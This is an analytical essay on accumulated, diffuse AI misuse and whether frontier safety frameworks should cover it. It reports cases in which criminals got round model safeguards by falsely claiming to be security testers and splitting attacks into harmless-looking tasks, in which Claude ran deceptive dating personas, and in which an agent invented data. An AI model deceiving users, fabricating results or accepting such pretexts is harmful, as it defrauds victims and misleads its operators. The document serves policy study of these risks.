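As N grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first part stays the same. The average of many unrelated losses therefore becomes very predictable, but correlation keeps the variance of the average from falling below s²r.

The table applies this to the 100,000 misusers, using an invented standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $40,000 for the harm each one causes.

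| Correlation between any two misusers | Standard deviation of the total | As a share of the expected $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $13 million | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | $400 million | 20% |
| 0.1 | $1.3 billion | 63% |

A correlation of 0.01 between two scammers is too small to notice when comparing them, but it makes the total more than 30 times as uncertain. The expected total is $2 billion in every row, so a shared cause does not by itself make misuse worse on average, but it does make very bad years possible, along with unusually good ones.

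Fires in separate towns are close to unrelated, so a company that insures a million houses can predict its yearly fire claims, but one earthquake can damage thousands of those houses at once. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks and rating agencies assumed that American mortgage defaults in different places were largely separate. House prices then fell across the country, and borrowers everywhere defaulted at the same time. The combined losses from these small defaults helped bring down some of the largest banks in the world.

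Misuses of AI can be correlated because criminals all over the world use the same few models. An update might make a popular model less likely to refuse harmful requests, or someone might publish a trick for getting past its filters. Someone might also find a way of cloning voices that defeats the telephone checks at many banks. In the clearest real case, the Grok episode, users with no connection to one another all misused the same product feature.

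When many misuses share a cause, a single fix can also address them all. X eventually restricted the feature for everyone, but no company can shut down thousands of scams that rely on different methods. Open-weight models are the worst case because everyone who downloads one gets the same weaknesses, and the developer cannot correct the copies.

### When an institution fails

If harms simply add up, the last theft of $20,000 counts as much as the first. That changes if the thefts damage a system that can collapse. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Any one of those withdrawals would hardly have affected a healthy bank. But each customer who rushed to withdraw gave the others a reason to do the same, and the withdrawals the bank could not meet mattered far more than the first ones.

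*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls such pathways non-linear. Chin classes an attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon as linear, because a capable model helps a malicious person, who then harms people directly. For non-linear risks, Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into an unforeseen disaster.

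Small damage leads to failure only if it builds up faster than the institution can repair it. Suppose that an election authority can no longer function once public distrust of it reaches 50 on some scale. Influence operations add a fixed amount of distrust each month, and the authority's own work removes a tenth of whatever distrust there already is. If D is the level of distrust and d is the monthly addition, then:

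next month's D = 0.9 × this month's D + d

Distrust settles at ten times d. If d is 4, distrust levels off at 40 and the authority survives, however many years the campaigns go on. If d is 6, which is 50% more misuse, distrust rises towards 60 and the authority collapses in the eighteenth month, when distrust passes 50.

The authority for which distrust has settled at 40 is also in more danger than it appears. A scandal that adds 15 points would raise that distrust to 55, whereas a trusted authority would stay well below the limit.

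The numbers are invented, and researchers do not have real ones. To apply the model to an actual institution, they would need to know how much damage AI misuse does, how quickly the institution recovers and where its breaking point is.

### One decisive event or a gradual collapse?

The best-known argument that small AI harms could end in disaster comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). It applies the same idea to existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Such catastrophes are far more severe than any threshold in American law or the companies' frameworks requires.

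Most writers on AI catastrophe have pictured it as sudden. The usual example is an AI system much more intelligent than people that pursues the wrong goal and takes control of the resources it needs. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), defines a catastrophe as a single, sudden and decisive event, as opposed to "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

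Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which AI causes a sudden existential catastrophe, with an accumulative hypothesis. In the latter, a series of smaller disruptions, none of which needs to be an existential threat by itself, gradually weakens society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

The two views overlap. Kasirzadeh's path also ends in a trigger, which Ord could call the decisive event, and Ord accepts that climate change comes from the small effects of everyone's choices. *The Precipice* also discusses "risk factors", conditions such as a war between great powers that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. In practice, the views differ on what to prevent. Someone who thinks only about the decisive event will guard against the trigger, while Kasirzadeh would also try to stop the damage that makes the trigger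 so dangerous.

### The story of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

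Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, and financial markets that were already unstable collapse. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, so riots spread and governments struggle to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

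The trigger is the weakest part of this scenario as an argument about small harms. The accumulative hypothesis requires only a modest disturbance to a fragile world, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even in a stable one. Accumulated distrust makes the disaster worse but doesn't cause it. The attack would pass every severity threshold discussed so far, and nearly all safety frameworks already cover cyberattacks.

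Much of the background damage, including unemployment, concentrated wealth and state surveillance, could also grow without any of a model's customers breaking a usage policy. A world without these harms would still have more scams, propaganda and hacked home appliances, but it is much less clear that it would be close to collapse.

The last step, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one, also needs more support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to support the claim that such a crisis would be permanent.

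*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this step separately. It argues that a case for existential risk has to explain how humanity's options become permanently unavailable. It writes the existential risk from a lesser catastrophe as p(1 − Q), where p is the probability of that catastrophe and Q is the probability that it does not become existential. If p were 10% and Q were 99%, the existential risk would be 0.1%. Kasirzadeh's scenario provides reasons to think p could be higher than people assume, but much less information about Q.

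Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, Jedlička argues, people have formed movements, passed laws and refused to use technologies. The paper cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may decide not to walk through.

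This criticism of the story is fair, though a little too harsh on the theory behind it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes the danger as the point where corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. But Kasirzadeh leaves the task of locating that point to other work, and calls for simulations of how the different kinds of feedback interact.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which does not require the collapse to be permanent. This removes the hardest step in the argument, and it is the relevant version for safety frameworks because their thresholds are set far below extinction. It still needs evidence that small misuses can bring an institution close to failure.

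### Harm that builds up in one person

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu look for such evidence in the history of social media. They argue that safety assessments concentrate on vivid disasters and single bad outputs, and so miss harm that develops over a long series of acceptable ones. They call this "trajectory neglect".

Li and colleagues' main example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person likes and keeps offering them, until the person finds it harder to consider other views. They call the scenario illustrative and say it isn't evidence that every system behaves this way.

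The research cited to show that small harms add up is mixed. One study of social networks found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later, which is an example of small rewards building up. Another found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. In a four-week trial, the kinds of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned to people made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

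The paper concerns ordinary users and their assistants, so it has little bearing on misuse by thousands of criminals. It does closely fit the romance scam, in which a long series of pleasant messages builds up one victim's trust. In the experiment with human and AI operators described earlier, safety filters flagged none of the conversations. Li and colleagues argue, correctly, that harm which is hard to see may still be important, and this is a reason to look for harm spread across a population. But such harm may also be small, and they don't estimate its size.

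### What 272 experts expect

When there is no direct evidence, researchers can ask experts for their best guess. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

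The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. They did this twice, assuming first that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and then that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts.

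| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 3.44 at most | At least 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 3.44 at most | At least 5% | 5% to 10% |

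The categories only partly match fraud, disinformation and election interference. "False or misleading information" means errors that AI systems spread by accident, so its 12.8% is not an estimate for propaganda. Manipulation appears under fraud, as something people do to their targets, and under dangerous capabilities, as something a model can do. The fraud category also includes plagiarism and sexual deepfakes.

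Even so, the panel did not see a sharp divide between the risks that frameworks cover and those they leave out. The experts thought that, with practical measures in place, a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was at most about two and a half times as likely as one from fraud. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 22.1% included disinformation and influence.

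These probabilities are probably too high. Every risk in the study received at least 5%, even unequal performance across groups and a lack of transparency. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in the last box because it is there. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that specialists who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

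For fraud, the answer also depends on which losses the experts counted. The scale doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so they could have added up five years of losses. At the FBI's 2025 rate, five years of American internet crime would total about $105 billion, which is catastrophic on this scale. Losses from complaints that mentioned AI would total about $4.5 billion, far below that level.

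In a comment on false information, at least one expert did add up the losses, putting Australian scam losses at around $10 billion a year and the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year worldwide, which is $100 billion divided by five. But Australia's anti-scam agency reported losses of about 2 billion Australian dollars for 2024. The researchers had first set the scale's catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion, partly because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

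The study is therefore good evidence that many specialists take diffuse misuse seriously, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It also cannot show how one would happen, because the experts were free to imagine different routes.

### Would societies adapt in time?

Societies usually respond as damage accumulates. In the late 2000s, spam made up more than 80% of all email. Filters then improved, and most users now see little of it, though at the time one could have argued convincingly that people would give up on email. British banks seem to have done something similar with impersonation fraud, where losses have fallen. Their response corresponds to the election authority repairing a larger share of the damage each month.

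Society may not adapt fast enough, though, and American fraud losses are still rising. Some ways of adapting also do harm. If people learn to doubt every video, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Jedlička, who criticises Kasirzadeh for leaving out society's response, thinks the largest disruptions may come from how people react to the expectation of very advanced AI, much as a false rumour can ruin a solvent bank if enough customers believe it.

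A related objection is that people can correct slow harm once they notice it, and the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, through billions of releases that were each trivial. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066. It helped that scientists could measure the damage directly, that a small number of companies made the gases, and that the limits were binding. A small number of companies also make the leading AI models, but nobody measures the damage from AI misuse nearly as well. Waiting is also riskier with a stolen election than with fraud, which banks can interrupt.

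Nobody has observed a tipping point caused by AI misuse. The closest case is Romania's annulled election, but the evidence of AI's role was weak and the country held a new vote within six months. Bank runs show that institutions can have tipping points, but not that courts, newspapers or election authorities have them, or that scams and fake accounts could push an institution past one. The lack of a collapse so far is only mildly reassuring, since an institution can look stable until shortly before it fails, but it means that people who predict a collapse have to explain how it would happen.

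Without such an explanation, almost anything can count as an accumulative risk, including spam, traffic and bad television, because their small harms add up. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex too. This reply is not enough, because a hypothesis that fits every possible history gives nobody a reason to act on it. A useful version would specify the institution at risk, what damages it, how it recovers and how it would fail. Someone could then check whether the damage was growing faster than the repairs. An account of bank fraud could meet that standard today, but accounts of "erosion of trust" mostly could not.

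### Harmless acts that do harm together

A separate question is who is to blame for harm that no one causes alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known discussion of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns his own victim's machine up a thousand notches, which causes terrible pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's machine up one notch. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but none of them can feel the difference that one notch makes, so each torturer can truthfully say that he made no one's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody.

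This argument matters more for influence operations than for scams. A scammer takes a noticeable amount from a particular person, which is enough to condemn the scam. One fake account among thousands doesn't change an election or detectably lower anyone's trust, but the people who run the accounts may together do serious damage.

A simpler explanation applies where there is a tipping point, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan has defended it for similar cases. If an act has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a $2 billion loss, its expected harm is $20,000. A person who does it is gambling with other people's money, even though the act will almost certainly make no difference.

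"Risk creep" can put developers in the position of Parfit's torturers, since each new model may add almost nothing to fraud while the total keeps rising. If Parfit is right, no developer can excuse itself by saying that its contribution was too small to notice, even if that is true. The comparison with torture is unfair in one way, because the models also do a great deal of good. But a company that counts the benefits of AI as a whole should count the harms in the same way.

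## What changes when AI agents run whole campaigns?

Much of the misuse described so far involves many people who each do a little harm with a model's help. With an AI agent, one person can harm thousands of people. That makes the harm easier to trace to a single source and harder to describe as diffuse.

A scammer who uses a chatbot still has to find victims, send the messages and arrange the payments. An agent can do all of this, finding suitable targets, contacting them, adapting to their responses, asking for money and starting again with someone else. Its operator sets the goal and may approve some of the steps. Most documented cases fall somewhere between a scammer using a chatbot and an agent running the whole scam.

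### What labour used to limit

The cost of labour limits how many people a criminal can afford to pursue. Suppose that a target pays with probability p and loses L dollars, and that pursuing each target costs the criminal c dollars. The attempt is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > c

If one target in 100 loses $2,000, each attempt brings in an average of $20. A gang that spends $50 on staff for each target would lose money, but one using an AI agent that costs $1 per target would make $19. At that price, even people who could lose only $200 would be worth pursuing. Anthropic concludes the same from hacking cases, where automation lowers an attacker's costs and leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth the effort become attractive. Cheaper labour can therefore increase the number of small harms as well as the size of the largest operations.

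Extortion and influence operations need labour too. An extortionist has to read stolen files to find out what the victim would pay to keep secret. A propagandist needs writers who know the local language and politics, and people to keep hundreds of fake personas consistent. Any large group also has to recruit and pay its members, who might quit or talk to the police.

Technical skill has also become less of a limit. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems, not in how much they know about hacking.

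Agents do less to ease the other limits. Stolen money has to pass through banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, which can freeze it, and the more a gang steals, the more it has to launder. Criminals need email, social media and payment accounts, which companies can close. Victims have limited attention and may become more suspicious as they receive more scams. Defenders can use agents too. In extortion, the victim still has to decide to pay, even if agents steal the files faster.

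### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks and made some of the decisions about which data to take. It then analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note. Demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal supplied the goal and standing instructions, which included a false claim to be an authorised security tester. Anthropic did not estimate what share of the work Claude did or report how many victims paid.

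Anthropic has described the human role in different ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months after the August account, its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said the humans in the earlier case were "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be true if the criminal directed the operation while Claude carried out each stage, but Klein's makes Claude sound much more independent.

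### A state-linked espionage campaign

The November document mainly described a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An operator entered a target, and a system built around Claude divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. People decided when to move from examining a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep.

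In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator worked for two to ten minutes. An operator who spent ten minutes on each four-hour run could in principle supervise 24 runs at once.

Claude exaggerated its findings, sometimes invented data, and reported passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

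Security experts disagreed about how much the case showed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said the campaign was "not fully automatic" and that people had done the hardest part, which was building the system around Claude. But he thought that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers' methods were all standard and that Anthropic had published no technical evidence other organisations could use to detect them. Klein replied that the company had shared such evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had actually speeded up. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher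 at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and suggested that they may have wanted to be seen.

These criticisms make the 80% to 90% figure hard to interpret, because it measures only the share of tactical work and leaves out the skill and planning behind it. None of them shows that the campaign did not happen.

### Break-ins in 2026

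By September 2026, Anthropic was describing similar methods among criminals, students and a lone activist as well as spies. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

| Operation | Targets | Results | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals apparently linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | One group took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single supplier | Set general goals and decided how to make money from the data |
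| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine or European governments | Copied email from at least eight organisations | Chose targets and adjusted the automated steps |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency | Built tools, read the results and took part in some break-ins |
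| One French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations | Got into at least 14 | Chose the targets and published the data |

The group that took the 200 customers' data also copied login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work, but gives no percentage for the other operations. The Russian-speaking spies had agents check whether security software detected their malware and rewrite it until it went undetected. The activist built a search engine for looking up the names of people linked to a political movement, using tens of millions of rows of data, much of it from earlier breaches.

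More automation did not always mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. People also generally still decided which organisations to attack and how to profit.

Outsiders have confirmed only parts of this. Microsoft's July 2026 description of one of the Russian-speaking group's methods supports that part of the account. But CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's account of how much work the agents did. Easterly's question about which tasks AI speeds up also applies to these cases.

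### Fraud and propaganda

The clearest case of automated deception of ordinary people involved more than 20 dating apps. A Chinese studio advertised the apps as fully human and filled them with fake people run by Claude. Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day.

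The apps gave users a limited number of messages and charged for more. Claude moved each conversation through a fixed series of stages and avoided requests for photos or video calls. The studio hired real people for the calls, which helped persuade users that the apps were genuine. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to these workers, and a model from another company suggested their replies.

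Claude kept up the deception in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users mentioned serious illness or distress. No single exchange showed how the studio made money, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic did not estimate how much users had lost. In 2025 it had found a bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers to send, so within a year automation had spread from writing messages to most of the business.

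Influence operations also became more automated, but most still lacked an audience. One operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested fake news from Claude in fixed batches and produced at least 300 false stories. A second program scheduled videos weeks in advance. Anthropic found no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that posted them. Anthropic also traced about 70 fake news sites to an advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those it identified drew little visible response.

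A campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. Most fake accounts have to build a trusting audience, but this agent started with people who already trusted the activist.

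The propaganda that reached the most real people came from operations that used state media, such as radio and television. Their operators already had an audience and used Claude to produce more material for it.

### Signs of a wider rise

Case studies cannot show how common these attacks are. On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the country could face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software companies were finding and fixing far more.

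Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by agents that used tools designed for security testing. Attackers ran the agents on cheap open models or on access that resellers sold illegally. The agency stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and attributed the change to greater speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

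*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not separate those from the rest. It may also exceed the number of attacks, because a single break-in at a supplier can lead several of its customers to report a breach.

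On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and testers had mistakenly given the models some extra access.

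This is good evidence that agents are increasing the volume of hacking, but much weaker evidence about fraud, for which the dating apps remain the best example.

### One operator, thousands of victims

Agents weaken one reason for calling these harms diffuse, which is that nobody is responsible for the total. This is true of 3,000 scammers who have only a chatbot in common. But if one person uses an agent to scam 25,000 people, the same operator, instructions and software cause all the losses, even if each victim loses only a small amount.

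This makes it easier to argue that the thefts are a single incident under SB 53. The argument is even easier for hacking, because if thieves break into one software supplier and take data from thousands of its customers, most people would call that one incident without any argument about a common scheme.

As far as anyone can tell, the documented cases are still far below California's $1 billion threshold. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. The dating apps would have had to take $40,000 from each of 25,000 people to reach it. The damage from the ShinyHunters break-ins is harder to estimate. The Act counts intangible property, which might include stolen data, but nobody has put a price on what the thieves took.

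Human oversight is a bigger obstacle to applying the Act than the number of incidents. People made important decisions in nearly all of these operations, so the operations may not meet the Act's condition that the model acts without meaningful oversight. A developer could argue that the spies who approved each attack in 2025 were supervising Claude. A regulator could reply that spending ten minutes reading the model's own summary, parts of which may be false, isn't meaningful supervision of four hours of work.

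Operators check an agent's results partly because it makes mistakes. As models become more reliable, criminals will have less reason to check, and more of their operations could meet the Act's condition. The Act might therefore exclude a case like the 2025 espionage campaign but cover an almost identical one a few years later.

Misuse can still be diffuse when agents run whole campaigns. Agents are cheap enough for many people to use, so 3,000 unrelated criminals could each run one. Each campaign would be larger and easier to trace to its operator than one run without an agent, but no single person or group would be responsible for the combined harm.

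### Why does volume count for hacking but not for fraud?

OpenAI already treats a greater volume of ordinary attacks as a route to severe harm, but only for cyberattacks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practical security flaws. OpenAI is concerned that automating and scaling up existing attacks could give attackers an advantage over defenders. The second cyber tier in OpenAI's legal-compliance framework similarly covers a model that gives small organisations a substantial boost by removing limits on scale.

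The dating apps replaced the labour of hundreds of people, roughly as this rule describes, but for deception instead of hacking. OpenAI has no equivalent threshold for fraud. Its compliance framework places extortion and theft by an autonomous model under loss of control, but the tiers for that risk measure how complex a task the model can complete and how well it can evade monitoring. None of the examples concerns how many people a model could cheat.

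There are good reasons to worry more about hacking than about fraud. A break-in can harm people who never dealt with the attacker, such as the customers of a software supplier or the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working. A scam victim's loss usually affects far fewer people. Many computers also share the same flaws, so more hacking can cause a sudden, very large loss, whereas more fraud mostly adds to a total that banks can watch.

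Hacking is also easier to test for. Researchers can build a network of practice machines and see whether a model gets in, but a realistic test of fraud would have to deceive real people. Hacking used to require expertise that few criminals had, whereas anyone can lie. On this view, an agent removes the main obstacle to hacking, but a scammer still has the same difficulty moving the money.

Large scams need more labour than that last argument implies. Gressel and colleagues found that most of this labour goes into conversations that a model could take over. The NCSC describes recent hacking in terms that would also fit automated fraud, as old methods used faster and more cheaply. Scammers may be able to manage without the best models, but apparently so can many hackers, since the agency found them using cheap open ones.

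The line between hacking and fraud is also hard to draw. OpenAI studies some abilities for possible severe risks, including the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. This includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means deceiving people to get access. An agent that tricks an employee into revealing a password shows an ability that OpenAI's framework covers, but if it tricks the same employee into sending their savings to a stranger, OpenAI leaves the matter to its usage policy. Meta avoided this problem in 2025 by listing large-scale scams under cybersecurity.

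The risk of knock-on damage is the best reason for a stricter rule on hacking. It could justify a much higher threshold for fraud, since a thousand extra scams are less likely than a thousand extra break-ins to shut down a hospital. It does not explain why OpenAI has no threshold for the volume of fraud.

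## Should frameworks cover diffuse misuse?

People who argue about whether safety frameworks should cover diffuse misuse are often answering different questions. Some ask whether it matters as much as the dangers the frameworks already cover, while others ask whether a release gate, a rule that holds back a model until its safeguards are good enough, is the right tool for it. A serious harm may still call for a different tool. Governments don't license breweries the way they license reactors, even though alcohol kills far more people than nuclear accidents do.

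A framework also involves more than deciding whether a model can launch. A company could test whether its models help people commit fraud and publish the results without ever delaying a launch over them.

### Does diffuse misuse matter as much?

The main argument for including diffuse misuse is that its total harm may exceed the harm from the events frameworks cover. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety should focus on harm that is already happening. The evidence for present harm is also stronger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks as strong and the actual harm as substantial, but considers the likelihood of catastrophic risks uncertain.

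The best reply is that an unlikely disaster can still outweigh a certain loss. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. Nobody knows the real probability, or how much fraud AI has added. The harm from diffuse misuse can plausibly match a $1 billion loss, the smallest catastrophe under California's law, but no one has shown that it matches the largest catastrophes.

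The comparison also depends on how people count harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) return to the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr distinguished societal risk, the chance of one event with many deaths, from individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. On the individual scale, one person disabled for a year counts as worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. Starr thought democracies use both scales, while autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal one.

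Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, but they also criticise developers' frameworks for setting safety targets without any public process for balancing the individual and societal scales. California's single-incident test is close to a pure societal scale. An individual scale would give much more weight to a retired person who loses everything to a scam, but little to a million people who each scroll past a fake post. It therefore supports covering fraud and sexual deepfakes more than propaganda.

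*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a harsher accusation, that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake rather than how severe it is. It found that none of 2,182 AI safety papers named Black communities. The paper studies AI research and focuses more on biased systems than on crime. It doesn't explain why developers leave fraud out of their frameworks, since fraud also hurts many wealthy investors. But only 28 of the papers addressed catastrophic risk, so it is hard to argue that safety researchers neglect smaller harms because they are busy with larger ones.

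Li and colleagues argue that accumulated harms should be taken seriously, without claiming that they are as severe as existential threats. The objections above do not refute this argument, and it is enough to justify measuring diffuse misuse.

### The dispute over Europe's list

In March 2025, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice made it voluntary for developers to assess several kinds of risk. Current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act warned in a letter published by Fortune (2025) that the change could let AI companies warp elections. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations objected that the draft had also downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.

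Assessing the risk of harmful manipulation is compulsory under the final Code. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, welcomed parts of the text, but he and other members alleged that the rules on assessing risk had become weaker, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The legislators had a good legal argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the definition doesn't establish which safeguards work against those risks.

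The European Partnership for Democracy wanted the Code to have a separate category for elections and civic discourse, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. Its list of threats included forged election records and personalised propaganda. Yet most of its proposed safeguards would not require anyone to hold back a model. They included labels for AI-generated political content, limits on deepfake features during campaigns and detection tools for election authorities. The organisation also complained that only 11% of participants in drafting the Code came from civil society, while nearly half came from industry. This complaint illustrates Khlaaf and Myers West's worry about who decides how much risk is acceptable.

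### What would a framework add?

A developer can see patterns across its users that nobody else can. A bank may notice a suspicious payment and a dating site may notice a fake profile, but the company whose model wrote the messages used in both may be able to connect them. Trust and safety teams already use this information to enforce usage policies, so collecting it doesn't require a framework. The information is also incomplete, because developers see only their own customers' requests and not the resulting losses. Developers' access to it is a good reason to require them to count and report the misuse they find, but a much weaker reason to set conditions on a model's release, because most of the information arrives after release.

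Another argument for inclusion is that a company which judges incidents one by one will miss their combined harm. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) made this criticism of the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh argued that several models could each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. Misinformation campaigns could also gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions without directly causing any catastrophe.

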